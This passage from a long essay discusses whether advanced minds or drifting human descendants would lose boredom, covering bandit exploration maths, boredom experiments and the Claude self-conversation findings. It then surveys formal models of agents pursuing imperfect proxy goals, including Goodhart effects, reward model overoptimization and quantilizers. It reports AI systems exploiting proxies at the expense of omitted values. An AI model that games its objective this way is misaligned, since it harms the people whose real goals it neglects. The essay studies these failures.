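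In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a limit on how little exploring a gambler can get away with. They considered strategies that eventually do well whatever the odds happen to be. Over a long run of *T* pulls, such a strategy must pull the worse machine, on average, at least about

ln(*T*) / *D*

times. Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *D* measures how quickly the results from the worse machine reveal that it is not the better one. For these two machines,

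*D* = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204.

The logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so the bound is 13.8 / 0.0204, or roughly 680 pulls. This is an approximation, because the result is exact only as *T* grows without limit. Some known strategies come close to the bound in long runs. A gambler using one of them makes under 0.1% of the million pulls on the worse machine and loses about $68 out of an expected $600,000. Making the game a thousand times longer adds only about 340 pulls of the worse machine.

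Cruder methods also stop exploring almost entirely. *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs* (Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues, 2021) describes a popular one, the Upper Confidence Bound. It adds a bonus of √(2 ln *n* / *n*ᵢ) to each machine's average payoff and plays the machine with the highest total, where *n* is the number of pulls so far and *n*ᵢ is the number of pulls on machine *i*. The bonus stands in for the value of information, so it is large for a machine the gambler has hardly tried and small for a familiar one. In our example, this rule would pull the worse machine about 2,500 times in a million, or a quarter of one percent of the time.

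Yudkowsky predicted roughly this pattern for a paperclip maximizer. It would put a lot of effort into research early on, do less as further research yielded less, and eventually use the best known method over and over.

Two machines offer very little to explore, and critics pointed out that a mind spreading through a galaxy would have an enormous number of options. One added that there would always be more to work out, because some classes of mathematical problem have no general method of solution. But a paperclip maximizer has no reason to work on a problem unless the answer helps it make paperclips. Even a very long search can end in something dull, and though the search may be fascinating, nobody needs to repeat it. Another commenter observed that players of middling skill use many different strategies, while near-perfect play tends to converge on a few. Chess databases that play endgames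 perfectly make moves that look arbitrary to people and illustrate none of the ideas that chess lovers enjoy. In 2022 players could finish the huge fantasy game *Elden Ring* in under seven minutes, mostly by running through a few doors and twitching in place.

### A world that keeps changing

The critics have a stronger argument against the assumption that the odds stay fixed. Agrawal and colleagues simulate an agent with a different pair of machines. One always pays 1. The other starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at every step, with equal probability, whether or not the agent plays it. While the agent stays with the steady machine, it becomes less certain what the other one pays. After 100 steps, the second machine's expected payoff is still 0, but there is a 46% chance that it pays more than 1, and it might pay 10 or more. Eventually it is worth checking, even though the steady machine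 still has the higher expected payoff on the next pull. If the payoff turns out to be low, the agent returns to the steady machine and grows less certain about the other one again.

For a maze in which the rewards swap places from time to time, they use a formula that shows how this depends on the rate of change. The value of rechecking a place *N* turns after the last visit is

*U*₀ × (1 − e^(−*kN*)),

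where *U*₀ is the most that a recheck can be worth and *k* reflects how often the world changes. Immediately after a visit, the value is zero. If *k* is 0.01, it climbs back to 63% of its maximum after 100 turns. If *k* is 0, it never recovers, and one visit is enough for all time.

We can roughly estimate the share of time spent exploring. Suppose the casino replaces both machines every 10,000 pulls with a new pair, again with odds of 0.6 and 0.5, and the gambler has to learn from scratch which is better. By the Lai–Robbins formula, the gambler would pull the worse machine about 450 times for each pair, or 4.5% of all pulls, for as long as the replacements continue. Faster change would raise this share, until the machines changed too fast for the gambler to use what they had learned.

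Rivals are a particularly durable source of change, because they respond to whatever an agent does. One commenter compared animals to make this point. Spiders, sea urchins and most fish seem to put up with extremely monotonous lives, whereas parrots, dogs and humans suffer from them. The animals that suffer tend to live a long time in varied or changing conditions, so they have to learn. He concluded that minds would go on learning, and getting bored, for as long as they had to compete, and that Yudkowsky's example takes for granted a single AI that has already won. This is a good objection to the endless replay as a forecast of what most minds would do. (Whether competition would also leave room for play is another matter.)

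However, exploring because the world keeps changing is different from enjoying novelty. A critic who thought boredom would arise on its own gave the example of a gold-mining agent that would never tire of digging holes but would soon tire of scientific research that brought in no gold. People who hope for an interesting future would want nearly the reverse.

An instrumental explorer would happily skip the search if given the answer. The gambler, for example, would have no reason to explore once given a reliable book of every machine's odds for all time. But a person who values novelty terminally wants to do some of the searching, which is why someone who loves detective novels would not want a friend to reveal how they all end.

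A civilization can also explore without exploration being part of anyone's life. Yudkowsky imagined aliens who keep replaying the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered, while unconscious machines do the drudgery of looking for a better one. Their civilization would explore as efficiently as it needed to, even though each alien would do the same thing forever.

### What bores people

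In a companion essay about boredom, Yudkowsky suggested that an activity becomes boring when it stops teaching us anything new. Playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever would be dreadful, even if the pixels changed color slightly each time. Yet nobody tires of breathing, or of thinking in general. He proposed that the novelty worth having lies in activities far above breathing but more specific than thinking. He meant this as an account of how boredom ought to work in the long run, and conceded that the brain probably relies on cruder signals, such as how predictable a sensation is.

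Some readers suspected that he was describing his own tastes. One said that plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and want a new car every year mainly for the status. Another mentioned people who have played *Mario Kart* thousands of times and still enjoy it. Defenders answered that lives that seem repetitive still vary in detail, and that no two races against friends are quite the same. Both sides seem partly right, so people probably vary a good deal in how much novelty they want.

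Experiments support the link between boredom and learning. Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, asked 25 Princeton students to predict numbers between 0 and 100. In some games the numbers clustered around a fixed average, so students could improve with practice. In others the numbers were random. In the rest, the computer showed students each number before they had to predict it. Students were most bored when they already had the answer, less bored when the numbers were random, and least bored when there was something to learn. The random numbers kept changing, so superficial variety was evidently not enough to prevent boredom.

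In their next experiment, 20 students could leave a game whenever they liked and start another. Accurate predictions earned points toward a cash bonus, so students could earn the most in games that revealed the answers. No student stayed in any game for the full hundred rounds, and they left the games with the answers sooner than the ones they could learn from, even though they lost points by leaving. In effect, they had the gambler's book of odds and gave it up. Geana and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Seeing more games might have helped students recognize each type sooner, in which case leaving was partly a sensible way to earn more later. Or students may have had a general bias toward exploring, acquired over evolution or during childhood, that persists even when exploring isn't rewarded. The researchers think it reasonable to suppose that information-seeking has acquired a value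 of its own, apart from immediate reward, much as Yudkowsky claimed.

Boredom also depends on what else a person could be doing. In a third experiment, 40 students played the same bandit game after researchers told them what they would do next. Students who expected to watch an interesting video found the game more boring than students who expected to count the words in an article about mathematical typography. Comparing the game with the video had no benefit, since the students could not leave early to watch it.

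Agrawal and colleagues explain such results by treating boredom as a signal of opportunity cost, the value of what one gives up by carrying on. In their account, boredom tracks the value of exploring the outside world, while mental fatigue tracks the value of pausing to think over what one already knows. This partly supports the critics, because any agent with limited time could use such a signal. But an agent could have the signal without feeling bored. The model also takes the agent's goals as given, so it can't show whether anyone values novelty for its own sake. The students who gave up points are better evidence on that question.

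Accounts of how much people hate monotony often cite a more dramatic study. Wilson et al. (2014), in *Challenges of the disengaged mind*, left students alone with their thoughts for 15 minutes in a bare room, where they could press a button to give themselves an electric shock. The students had already felt the shock, and the main analysis included only those who had said they would pay to avoid another. Even so, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once, and one man did it 190 times. The researchers concluded that many people find being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that they prefer pain.

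That conclusion looks too strong. In *Is thinking really aversive?*, Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) reexamined the data and found that, of the 18 people who shocked themselves, 14 said they had been curious about the shock and only four mentioned boredom. On average, participants found the thinking somewhat enjoyable and rated the shock as only slightly unpleasant. In *Would you fund this movie?*, Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied that they too had expected people to enjoy thinking, and that their results had surprised them.

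*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) then reported four experiments with 254 people, using shocks adjusted to be slightly painful for each person. In the first experiment, participants could choose among weaker, familiar, stronger and random shocks, and 62 of 70 shocked themselves. Most people tried every kind, though anyone who only wanted a distraction should have favored the weakest. In a later experiment, helping people to think pleasant thoughts did not stop them from shocking themselves. Eder and colleagues concluded that many participants were curious about what the shocks would feel like.

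Curiosity fits Yudkowsky's claim at least as well as escape from boredom would, since the participants accepted pain for information they had no obvious use for. But the median participant in the first experiment took ten shocks, which seems like more than curiosity about four buttons requires, and more bored participants tended to take more, so some were probably just passing the time.

### Curiosity and repetition in artificial agents

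If exploring were enough to produce a humanlike taste for novelty, engineers should have found such a taste easy to create. They have often given learning agents an extra reward for curiosity, because agents that rely on rare external rewards may wander for a long time without finding any. In a common version, the agent earns a reward whenever it fails to predict what happens.

In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI put a television in a virtual maze and let a curious agent change the channel. Its progress through the maze slowed sharply, because the television kept supplying pictures the agent could not predict. Researchers call this failure the noisy TV problem. Geana and colleagues recount that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed a possible remedy in the early 1990s, which was to make an agent bored both by what it has already learned and by what is too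 random to learn. Such an agent would seek out places where its predictions are improving and lose interest in static for the same reason that the students got bored with random numbers.

The episode shows that a drive toward novelty can be useful enough for engineers to add one, which supports the critics. It also shows that a slightly wrong version of the drive can produce worthless behavior. The agent in front of the television keeps earning its curiosity reward because the screen keeps surprising it. It closely resembles Yudkowsky's aliens, who need only a new shade of pixel to cure their boredom.

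Newer evidence comes from language models. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that models give strikingly similar answers even to open-ended requests, and that only changes to their training would fix this. In its best-known example, it reported that responses to a request for a metaphor about time fell into just two groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalyzed the responses and found that they did not form two groups. Some of the sameness remained after their checks, but much of it came from comparing answers to one question with answers to unrelated questions. They also found that prompting reliably made responses more diverse, and left open whether the hivemind effect is real.

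Even if models' tendency to repeat themselves is real, it is weak evidence about boredom. A model that produces the same metaphor in a thousand separate conversations usually has no memory of the other 999. A test for boredom requires an agent that can detect the repetition and has something else it could do.

Conversations between two copies of a model come closer to this, because the whole exchange stays in the model's context. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic connected pairs of copies and told them little except that they could do as they liked. The copies soon began discussing consciousness, then expressed gratitude to each other, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages that stood for silence. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96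 times per transcript, and one transcript contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. In about 13% of tests that gave the model a specific task or role, it drifted into the same state within 50 turns.

The two models may have kept repeating themselves only because they had no way to leave. When Anthropic let them end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before any of the bliss. They may simply have learned from human writing that conversations end with thanks and a goodbye. Neither result shows that the models enjoyed the repetition or were bored by it, so this may not be a small version of the endless replay, in which minds repeat their favorite thing because they don't get bored.

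The state they settle into also varies from model to model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarizes later tests in which Anthropic ran 200 such conversations with each of seven models. The most common main topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations), performativity for Claude Opus 4.6 (about 46%), and the conversation itself for Claude Haiku 4.5 (about half). These models come from the same company and were built by broadly similar methods, so the differences suggest that what a mind does without a task depends on details of how it was made, though chatbots talking for thirty turns are very unlike agents pursuing a goal for centuries.

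### What drift would have to remove

The evidence favors Yudkowsky on the narrow point that a capable mind can explore as much as its goals require without valuing novelty for its own sake. The critics are right that such a mind would rarely fall into an endless loop while the world still held surprises that mattered to its goals. An AI with rivals or unsolved problems would keep investigating them, and some of what it did might interest us. How interesting its future would be depends on how fast its circumstances changed and what it had left to learn, and we can't infer either from its intelligence.

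Unlike an AI built from scratch, human descendants would inherit our boredom along with our other tastes, so drift would have to weaken or remove it. While exploring remained useful, liking it for its own sake might be a convenient way to get it done, as it apparently was for our ancestors. The risk of losing boredom would be greater for descendants who could edit their own minds and had machines to explore for them. They might find boredom a nuisance during repetitive work and turn it down, at first only during working hours.

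## Mathematical models of pursuing a slightly wrong goal

Descendants who gave less weight to an inherited value such as boredom would have more time and matter for everything else. How much of the future's original worth survived would depend on how they used that time and matter. Several groups of researchers have modelled this mathematically, mostly by describing a designer who gives an AI an imperfect goal. The same mathematics applies if the designer stands for people with the original values and the AI for descendants whose values have drifted.

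### When a goal leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents the best-known model. It describes the state of the world, *s*, by a list of *L* numbers, one for each attribute the designer cares about, such as health or friendship. The true value *U*(*s*) rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, where *C* is a cost function that also rises with every attribute. Each attribute *k* also has a floor *b*ₖ, the lowest level it can reach.

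The agent pursues a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. It may weigh these in any way, as long as it prefers more of each, and it gradually changes the world to raise its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state *s*\*, then

*s*\*ₖ = *b*ₖ for every omitted attribute *k*.

Once the world settles, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. Suppose the proxy omits friendship, and friendship is still above its floor. The agent could lower friendship slightly without reducing its score, then raise its score by spending the freed resources on something in its proxy, so the world has not settled yet.

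This need not be harmful, because the floor might be quite comfortable. The second theorem is about how bad things can get, and it relies on a condition called compactness. For every level of value *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* must be closed and bounded. Roughly, if you push the world far enough in any direction, you reach something either impossible or worse than *u*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds if and only if, for every *u*, every incomplete proxy and every omitted attribute *k*, there is some level *B* such that

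if *b*ₖ < *B*, then *U*(*s*) eventually ends up at or below *u*.

So if the omitted attributes can fall far enough, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad, no matter which attributes the proxy includes or how the agent pursues it.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" uses the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and because users have limited attention, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximize the sum of those two. Total value rises at first and then drops below its starting level. The same happens if the system maximizes any other pair.

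Some of the value survives, however. Attention use depends on the square of each attribute, so an attribute at −7 would use as much as one at 7, and the natural floor is therefore zero. In the best possible state, all four attributes are at 5 (4 × 5² = 100) and the total is 20. The system instead lets diversity and well-being fall to zero and raises revenue and engagement to √50, or about 7.07 each. The total is then 14.1, or 71% of the best possible value. If the system maximizes the sum of *J* of the *L* attributes, a fraction √(*J*/*L*) survives. This is 87% when it leaves out one attribute of four, and 98% when it leaves out one of thirty.

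If value were the product of the four attributes instead of their sum, no value would survive, because two of the factors would be zero. The agent would behave the same way in either case, so studying the agent isn't enough to determine how much value it has destroyed. The loss depends on how the parts of a future combine into its total value, which is a question for ethical theory.

### How low a neglected attribute can fall

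In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth examines these theorems in a simpler world with only two attributes, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). Value is *x* + *y*, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither attribute can fall below zero. In the best state both are about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An agent that pursues only happiness ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero, so 64% of the best possible value survives. If both attributes started at 3, pursuing only happiness would lower total value from 6 to 4.25. If both started at 2, it would raise the total slightly, from 4 to 4.25.

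Now suppose beauty could fall to −10. The agent would let it, although this would raise happiness only from 4.25 to 4.32, and the total would be −5.7. If beauty could fall to −100, the total would be about −96. The harm in the theorem is unlimited because the agent will sacrifice any amount of an omitted attribute for any gain in its proxy, however small.

Many of the goods in this debate seem to have a natural floor of zero, since a future can't contain less than zero novelty or friendship. Freedom from suffering is different, because descendants who had stopped caring about suffering might allow an enormous amount of it, and on many ethical views that could outweigh everything good in their future. So the worst cases in this model seem more relevant to a loss of compassion than to a loss of boredom.

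Neth objects that compactness doesn't guarantee any harm, because the harm also depends on a low floor. He also objects that it excludes every value function with a lower limit, although a wrong goal can do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. To show this, he applies an S-shaped curve to the total *x* + *y*, so that every state scores between 0 and 1. Compactness then fails, but the agent still pushes the world into the same corner.

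He proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds if, in every best possible state, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. The agent's final state is then worse than the best. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. The agent then leaves things worse than doing nothing would. In his example, the agent's final state is 2.4 worse than the best state wherever the world starts. Compared with doing nothing, it is 1.75 worse if both attributes start at 3 and slightly better if both start at 2.

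These conditions are more plausible than compactness, partly because they imply less. Both could hold even if the agent's final state were only 0.01% worse, whereas value fragility requires losing nearly everything. They also describe only the final state, so we can't infer how long the decline would take without further assumptions.

### Changing the goal along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a designer who can give the agent a new proxy at regular intervals. If the agent might severely reduce an omitted attribute for almost no gain, the designer can guarantee avoiding harm only by switching it off at once. They therefore assume that the agent reduces an omitted attribute only to increase one in its proxy.

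The designer should then choose attributes by their sensitivity, meaning how much value a little more of the attribute would add relative to the resources it uses. If the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, small improvements in its score are also real improvements. The designer must replace the proxy before the world changes so much that this is no longer true. If the agent can also keep omitted attributes constant, the designer can reach the best possible state by repeatedly giving it a proxy made up of only the most and least sensitive attributes.

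Suppose the website starts with revenue at 8, engagement and diversity at 4 each, and well-being at 2. The squares add to 100, and the total value is 18. Well-being is the most sensitive attribute and revenue the least. If the system maximizes the sum of those two and leaves the others alone, both move to 5.83 and the total rises to 19.7. A second round with revenue and diversity and a third with engagement and well-being bring all four to 5, for the maximum total of 20, even though the goal never includes more than two attributes at a time.

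Neth doubts that designers could do this in practice. They would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one mattered, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. The agent would also have to avoid disturbing things nobody can measure. He suggests the more modest policy of pursuing the best available proxy and stopping when things seem to be getting worse. People would still need to notice the decline, which may be hard if the harm is delayed or has several possible causes.

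Correcting drift would be harder still, because it requires someone who still holds the original values and has the power to act on them. If a whole civilization's values drift, the people who would correct the drift have drifted too.

### One misjudged state

The agents so far ignore whole attributes. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, asked whether ruin is still possible when a goal matches the original values almost perfectly. They write *f* for the original value function, *g* for the agent's, and *k* for the agent's optimizing power. They call *g* η-catastrophic if

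lim sup E[*f*] ≤ η as *k* → ∞,

whatever the starting conditions and method of optimization. In words, as the agent grows more powerful, the expected value of the world by the original standard ends up no higher than η. If η is the lowest value possible, they simply call *g* catastrophic.

The simplest model is a world with *N* possible states. People's values, *f*, and the goal being tested, *g*, each score every state from 0 to 1. The designers have a test that ensures *f* and *g* differ on no more than a fraction β of the states. If people consider no state perfect, so that *f* is always below 1, a catastrophic goal can pass this test whenever β ≥ 1/*N*, which means whenever the test allows *f* and *g* to differ on even one state.

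Cross and colleagues describe two trains approaching a junction. An agent controls two switches, so there are four possible outcomes. People score the outcome 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn, because the trains then crash. An agent that agrees with people about the first three outcomes but scores the crash 1.0 will cause the crash. With twenty switches there would be 1,048,576 outcomes, and an agent could be right about all but one of them and still cause a catastrophe.

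People who would be fully satisfied with many different states are better protected from a slightly wrong goal. If they give *P* states a perfect score and distinguish at least three levels of value, a goal must be wrong about at least *P* + 1 states to be catastrophic. It must give every perfect state too low a score, since otherwise the agent might end up in one, and it must give the worst state too high a score.

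In the second version of the model, *n* numbers between 0 and 1 describe the world, and value changes continuously from one state to the next. Designers can require that *f* and *g* rarely differ by more than some small tolerance. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic goal can pass any such test, however strict. To construct such a goal, they start with the original values and add a spike at the worst state that rises to 1. They also lower the high points elsewhere so that no other state scores as high. The spike can be so thin that a tested state almost never falls on it.

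Such a spike has to be very steep. Suppose neither value function could change by more than 2 points per unit of distance. In a one-dimensional world, an agent that scored our worst state as 1 would have to disagree with us by more than 0.1 about at least 22% of all states, so a decent test would catch it. But with ten dimensions, the region where it must disagree can be less than a millionth of all states. Real futures vary in far more than ten ways, so limiting how sharply value changes between nearby states offers little protection by itself.

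The proofs establish that some ruinous goals would pass these tests but, as Cross and colleagues stress, not that training or value drift would produce one. They describe the spiked goal as not particularly natural, and expect that most natural goals that passed a strict test would be well aligned. Estimating the danger requires knowing how likely each goal is, and their model does not include those probabilities.

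If the railway agent mistakenly gave a score of 1.0 to one outcome chosen at random, the average result would be (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0)/4 = 0.5. A maximizer with one large random error ends up in a random state, so the damage depends on how good a typical state is. A typical setting of the switches is tolerable, but most arrangements of a galaxy's matter are presumably lifeless. Random errors would therefore be far more dangerous in a mind that searches through every physical possibility than in descendants who choose among recognizable ways of life. Ordinary drift also seems unlikely to create a large error about a single outcome, because it mostly makes people care a little more or less about familiar things.

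### Wrong trade-offs with nothing left out

A goal can include every attribute and still weigh them wrongly, which seems much closer to how values usually drift. In the third version of Cross and colleagues' model, the agent always prefers more of each attribute, as people do, but may trade one against another at different rates. The possible amount of each attribute is limited, and the agent will end up on the frontier, where nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. Cross and colleagues prove that some goal of this kind is η-catastrophic if and only if some state on the frontier is worth η or less. In their example, an agent that runs a restaurant cares about both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction, but might serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

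The same theorem limits the damage. On the recommendation website, the worst state on the frontier has one attribute at 10 and the others at zero, for a total of 10. So pursuing a goal that values all four attributes, however badly it weighs them, loses at most half of the best possible value. All value can be lost only if the worst of all possible states is on the frontier, which Cross and colleagues consider possible but not very natural.

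The theorem also allows the agent's trade-offs to differ from ours by any amount, so it doesn't show that slightly wrong trade-offs are ruinous. Suppose people value two attributes as 2*a* + *b*, and their descendants value them as *a* + 2*b*, a fairly large change. If the attributes are limited by *a*² + *b*² ≤ 100, the descendants' favourite state is worth 80% as much to the original people as their own favourite. If the limit is instead *a* + *b* ≤ 10, with neither attribute below zero, the original people would put everything into *a*, but their descendants would put everything into *b*, which is worth half as much to the original people.

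With that second limit, much smaller differences in values can change the future just as much. People who value 1.01*a* + *b* would still choose only *a*, and descendants who value *a* + 1.01*b* would still choose only *b*. But the original people would count this as a loss of only 1%, because they care almost equally about both. The descendants' lives could look completely different and still keep nearly everything their ancestors valued.

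Valuing a means as an end can do much more damage. In a model from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent passes through an instrumental goal on the way to a terminal goal worth *M* points, then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the proxy wrongly gives *M*/20 points for each step at the instrumental goal. If a full cycle takes a hundred steps, pursuing the terminal goal earns roughly *M*/100 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns *M*/20. The agent therefore stays there and never reaches the terminal goal again.

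People's values could plausibly drift like this. Someone who saves money to start a family may come to enjoy saving for its own sake and never find the right moment to stop. Even if they value money far less than a family, money is always available, whereas a family takes years of effort. A small error in someone's values can do great harm when it adds an easy, worthless goal that competes with one that is valuable but slow to achieve.

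### Rare but enormous errors

*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy stops tracking the true goal at extreme values, from the milder regressional Goodhart. An example of the milder effect is a manager who hires the applicant with the best test score. The manager is partly selecting for luck, so the applicant will probably be good, but not as good as the score suggests. Simple statistics can correct for this. Extremal Goodhart is more worrying because the search reaches cases unlike any seen before, where the proxy may fail without warning. Researchers have measured this kind of failure in language models, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a simple example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a model that scores answers may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

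El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how much harm such errors do. In their model,

*M* = *G* + ξ,

where *M* is the measured score, *G* is the true goal and ξ is the error. A search keeps only the options with the highest measured scores, and they calculated what happens to the true goal as the search becomes more selective.

The answer depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. A normal distribution has a light tail, so errors ten times the usual size practically never occur. A power law has a heavy tail, so enormous errors occasionally occur. An option with an extremely high score is probably excellent if large errors are rarer than large true values, but probably ordinary and badly overestimated if large errors are more common.

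When the error is independent of the goal, the main results are as follows.

| True goal | Error | As the search becomes more selective |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, though differences in score slowly become less informative |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal rises and then levels off, close to 1 if errors are small |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to the average of a random pick |
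| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | The score becomes an almost perfect guide |
| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail | Among the top options, higher scores go with lower true value |

Even when a score correlates strongly with the goal, selecting hard on it can do harm if its errors follow a power law. As a rough guide, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that with a correlation of 0.9, a search should be no more selective than taking the top 49% of options. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and safely taking the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995. The limit can be much looser if the goal also has a heavy tail. In one such case, the harm began only when the search kept fewer than about one option in four million.

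When the goal's value lies between 0 and 1 and the error is independent of it, a heavy-tailed error at worst makes the search no better than choosing at random. As with the railway agent's random error, nearly all the value is then lost only if most options are nearly worthless. The search can do worse than random only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a heavier tail where the goal's value is lower. As the search becomes more selective, the average value of the goal falls without limit.

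El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose users gradually come to prefer whatever it shows them. The measure they used to choose among algorithms had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but it underestimated this effect. Of 100,000 algorithms, the best scored 56,539 on the true goal, while the one with the highest measured score got 986, less than 2% as much. The scoring rule probably exaggerated the gap, because a few near-perfect matches between the content and the user's taste could make up most of the total. A perfect match earned 100,000 points in a single round, while a miss of 0.1 earned about 100. They do not treat the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

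Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, looked more closely at errors that depend on the goal. They found that if the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the goal rises without limit as the score rises, whatever the correlation between goal and error. For example, if the goal has four times the variance of the error and they are uncorrelated, each extra point of score brings about 0.8 points of real value. In their heavy-tailed example, however, the worst options tend to have the largest errors, so as the score rises, the goal falls from an average of 1 toward zero, its lowest possible value.

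They report that this fall is faster when the error has a lighter tail, because they compare searches that require the same score, and a given high score is much rarer when the tail is light. The difference disappears if the searches are equally selective. In their example, if a search keeps only one option in a million, the average value of the goal is about one millionth whether the tail is fairly light or fairly heavy. The link between bad options and large errors causes the fall.

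When resources are limited, the options that score highest on an agent's proxy can also be the worst for everything the proxy omits, because the agent can reach those scores only by taking resources from those things. Neth suggests that this helps explain why correlations disappear under optimization.

One remedy is to search less selectively. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced Jessica Taylor's proposal for quantilizers, a milder alternative to maximizers. Taylor was worried about cases such as an AI that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care if it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts with ordinary options, such as the trades a person might make, ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. Any kind of option that has probability *p* among the ordinary ones is then picked with probability at most *p*/*q*. If one ordinary trade in a million would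 crash the market, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% makes such a trade at most once in 10,000 choices on average. A maximizer would make that trade every time if it scored highest.

Cross and colleagues also recommend designs of this kind, but the guarantee covers only one choice at a time. After 10,000 independent choices, the chance of at least one crash could reach 63%. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter also pointed out that nobody has settled how to train a quantilizer. Still, people who mostly copy existing customs and choose among the better ones behave a little like quantilizers, which may be one reason human values have drifted so far without ruining everything.

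### A case of graceful loss

A simple illustration shows how even an essential good can lose most of its weight without the future losing most of its value. The numbers are invented. Suppose that the original value of a future is the geometric mean of four goods,

*V* = (*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄)^(1/4),

so that nothing can make up for the complete absence of any one of them. A descendant has a fixed budget and divides it among the goods in proportion to its own weights, *w*₁ to *w*₄, which add up to 1. The original values would give each good a weight of 0.25. The fraction of the value that survives is therefore

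(*w*₁*w*₂*w*₃*w*₄)^(1/4) / 0.25.

If the weight on one good falls and the other three share the difference equally, the results are:

| Weight on the neglected good | Value kept |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% |
| 0.10 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 55% |
| 0.001 | 31% |
| 0 | 0% |

Descendants who had lost 96% of their ancestors' concern for one good would still keep more than half of the value. They would lose all of it only if their concern for that good fell to exactly zero.

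These descendants give something to every good because they also want a mix. Suppose instead that they multiplied the amount of each good by its weight and added up the results. If a unit of every good took the same resources to produce, they would put nothing into any good with a lower weight than the others. Reducing one weight from 0.25 to 0.24 would then eliminate that good and destroy all of the value, whereas the same change would lose about 0.03% of the value if the descendants wanted a mix. But if the original values also added up the goods, with equal weights, eliminating one would lose nothing, because the others would fully replace it.

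In these models, therefore, nearly all value is lost only when several conditions hold together. Some good must be indispensable under the original values, or its absence must allow something terrible enough to outweigh everything else. The descendants must leave that good out almost entirely, because they either do not value it or will give it up for slightly more of something else. A large error about some terrible state could have the same effect. The descendants must also optimize thoroughly, with nobody able to correct them. Yudkowsky's three minds meet all these conditions by design.

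Human descendants might not meet the conditions these models assume. Most people want some of each of many things, and care less about getting more of what they already have plenty of. Descendants who inherited this tendency could change their priorities a lot before they gave up anything entirely. If they lost it, even small differences in their priorities could become dangerous.

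## How ethical theories add up the value of a future

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* is the fullest recent attempt to answer the ethical question of whether the parts of a whole future add up or multiply. It concludes that most plausible moral views are fussy, so few of the likely futures are mostly great, and it gives two separate arguments for this.

The argument doesn't assume that there are objective moral truths. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill writes that someone who doubts them can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. That person can therefore still ask how much of what they would value on reflection would survive in descendants whose values differ.

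### A utopia with one thing wrong

The main test case is the future of a hundred billion happy, free people described earlier, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia. Its people can choose among many cultures, science advances safely, and animals and artificial minds hardly suffer. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the argument, they conclude that even a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction would be better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Their first reason is that such a future could have a serious flaw that nobody living in it would notice.

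A future might fall far short of its possible value simply by being too small. A galaxy full of flourishing people could be worth billions of times as much as a civilization around one star, but nobody in the smaller civilization would feel the lack, and the additional people would never exist.

A future society might also mistreat digital minds, which could greatly outnumber biological people. No policy towards them is safe on every reasonable view. If people own these minds as they now own software, the minds may be content but have far worse lives than they could have had, and owning them might be wrong in any case. If they instead get full voting rights and multiply quickly, they will soon control most of society, and anyone who thinks human values have special importance could regard that as the loss of almost everything that matters.

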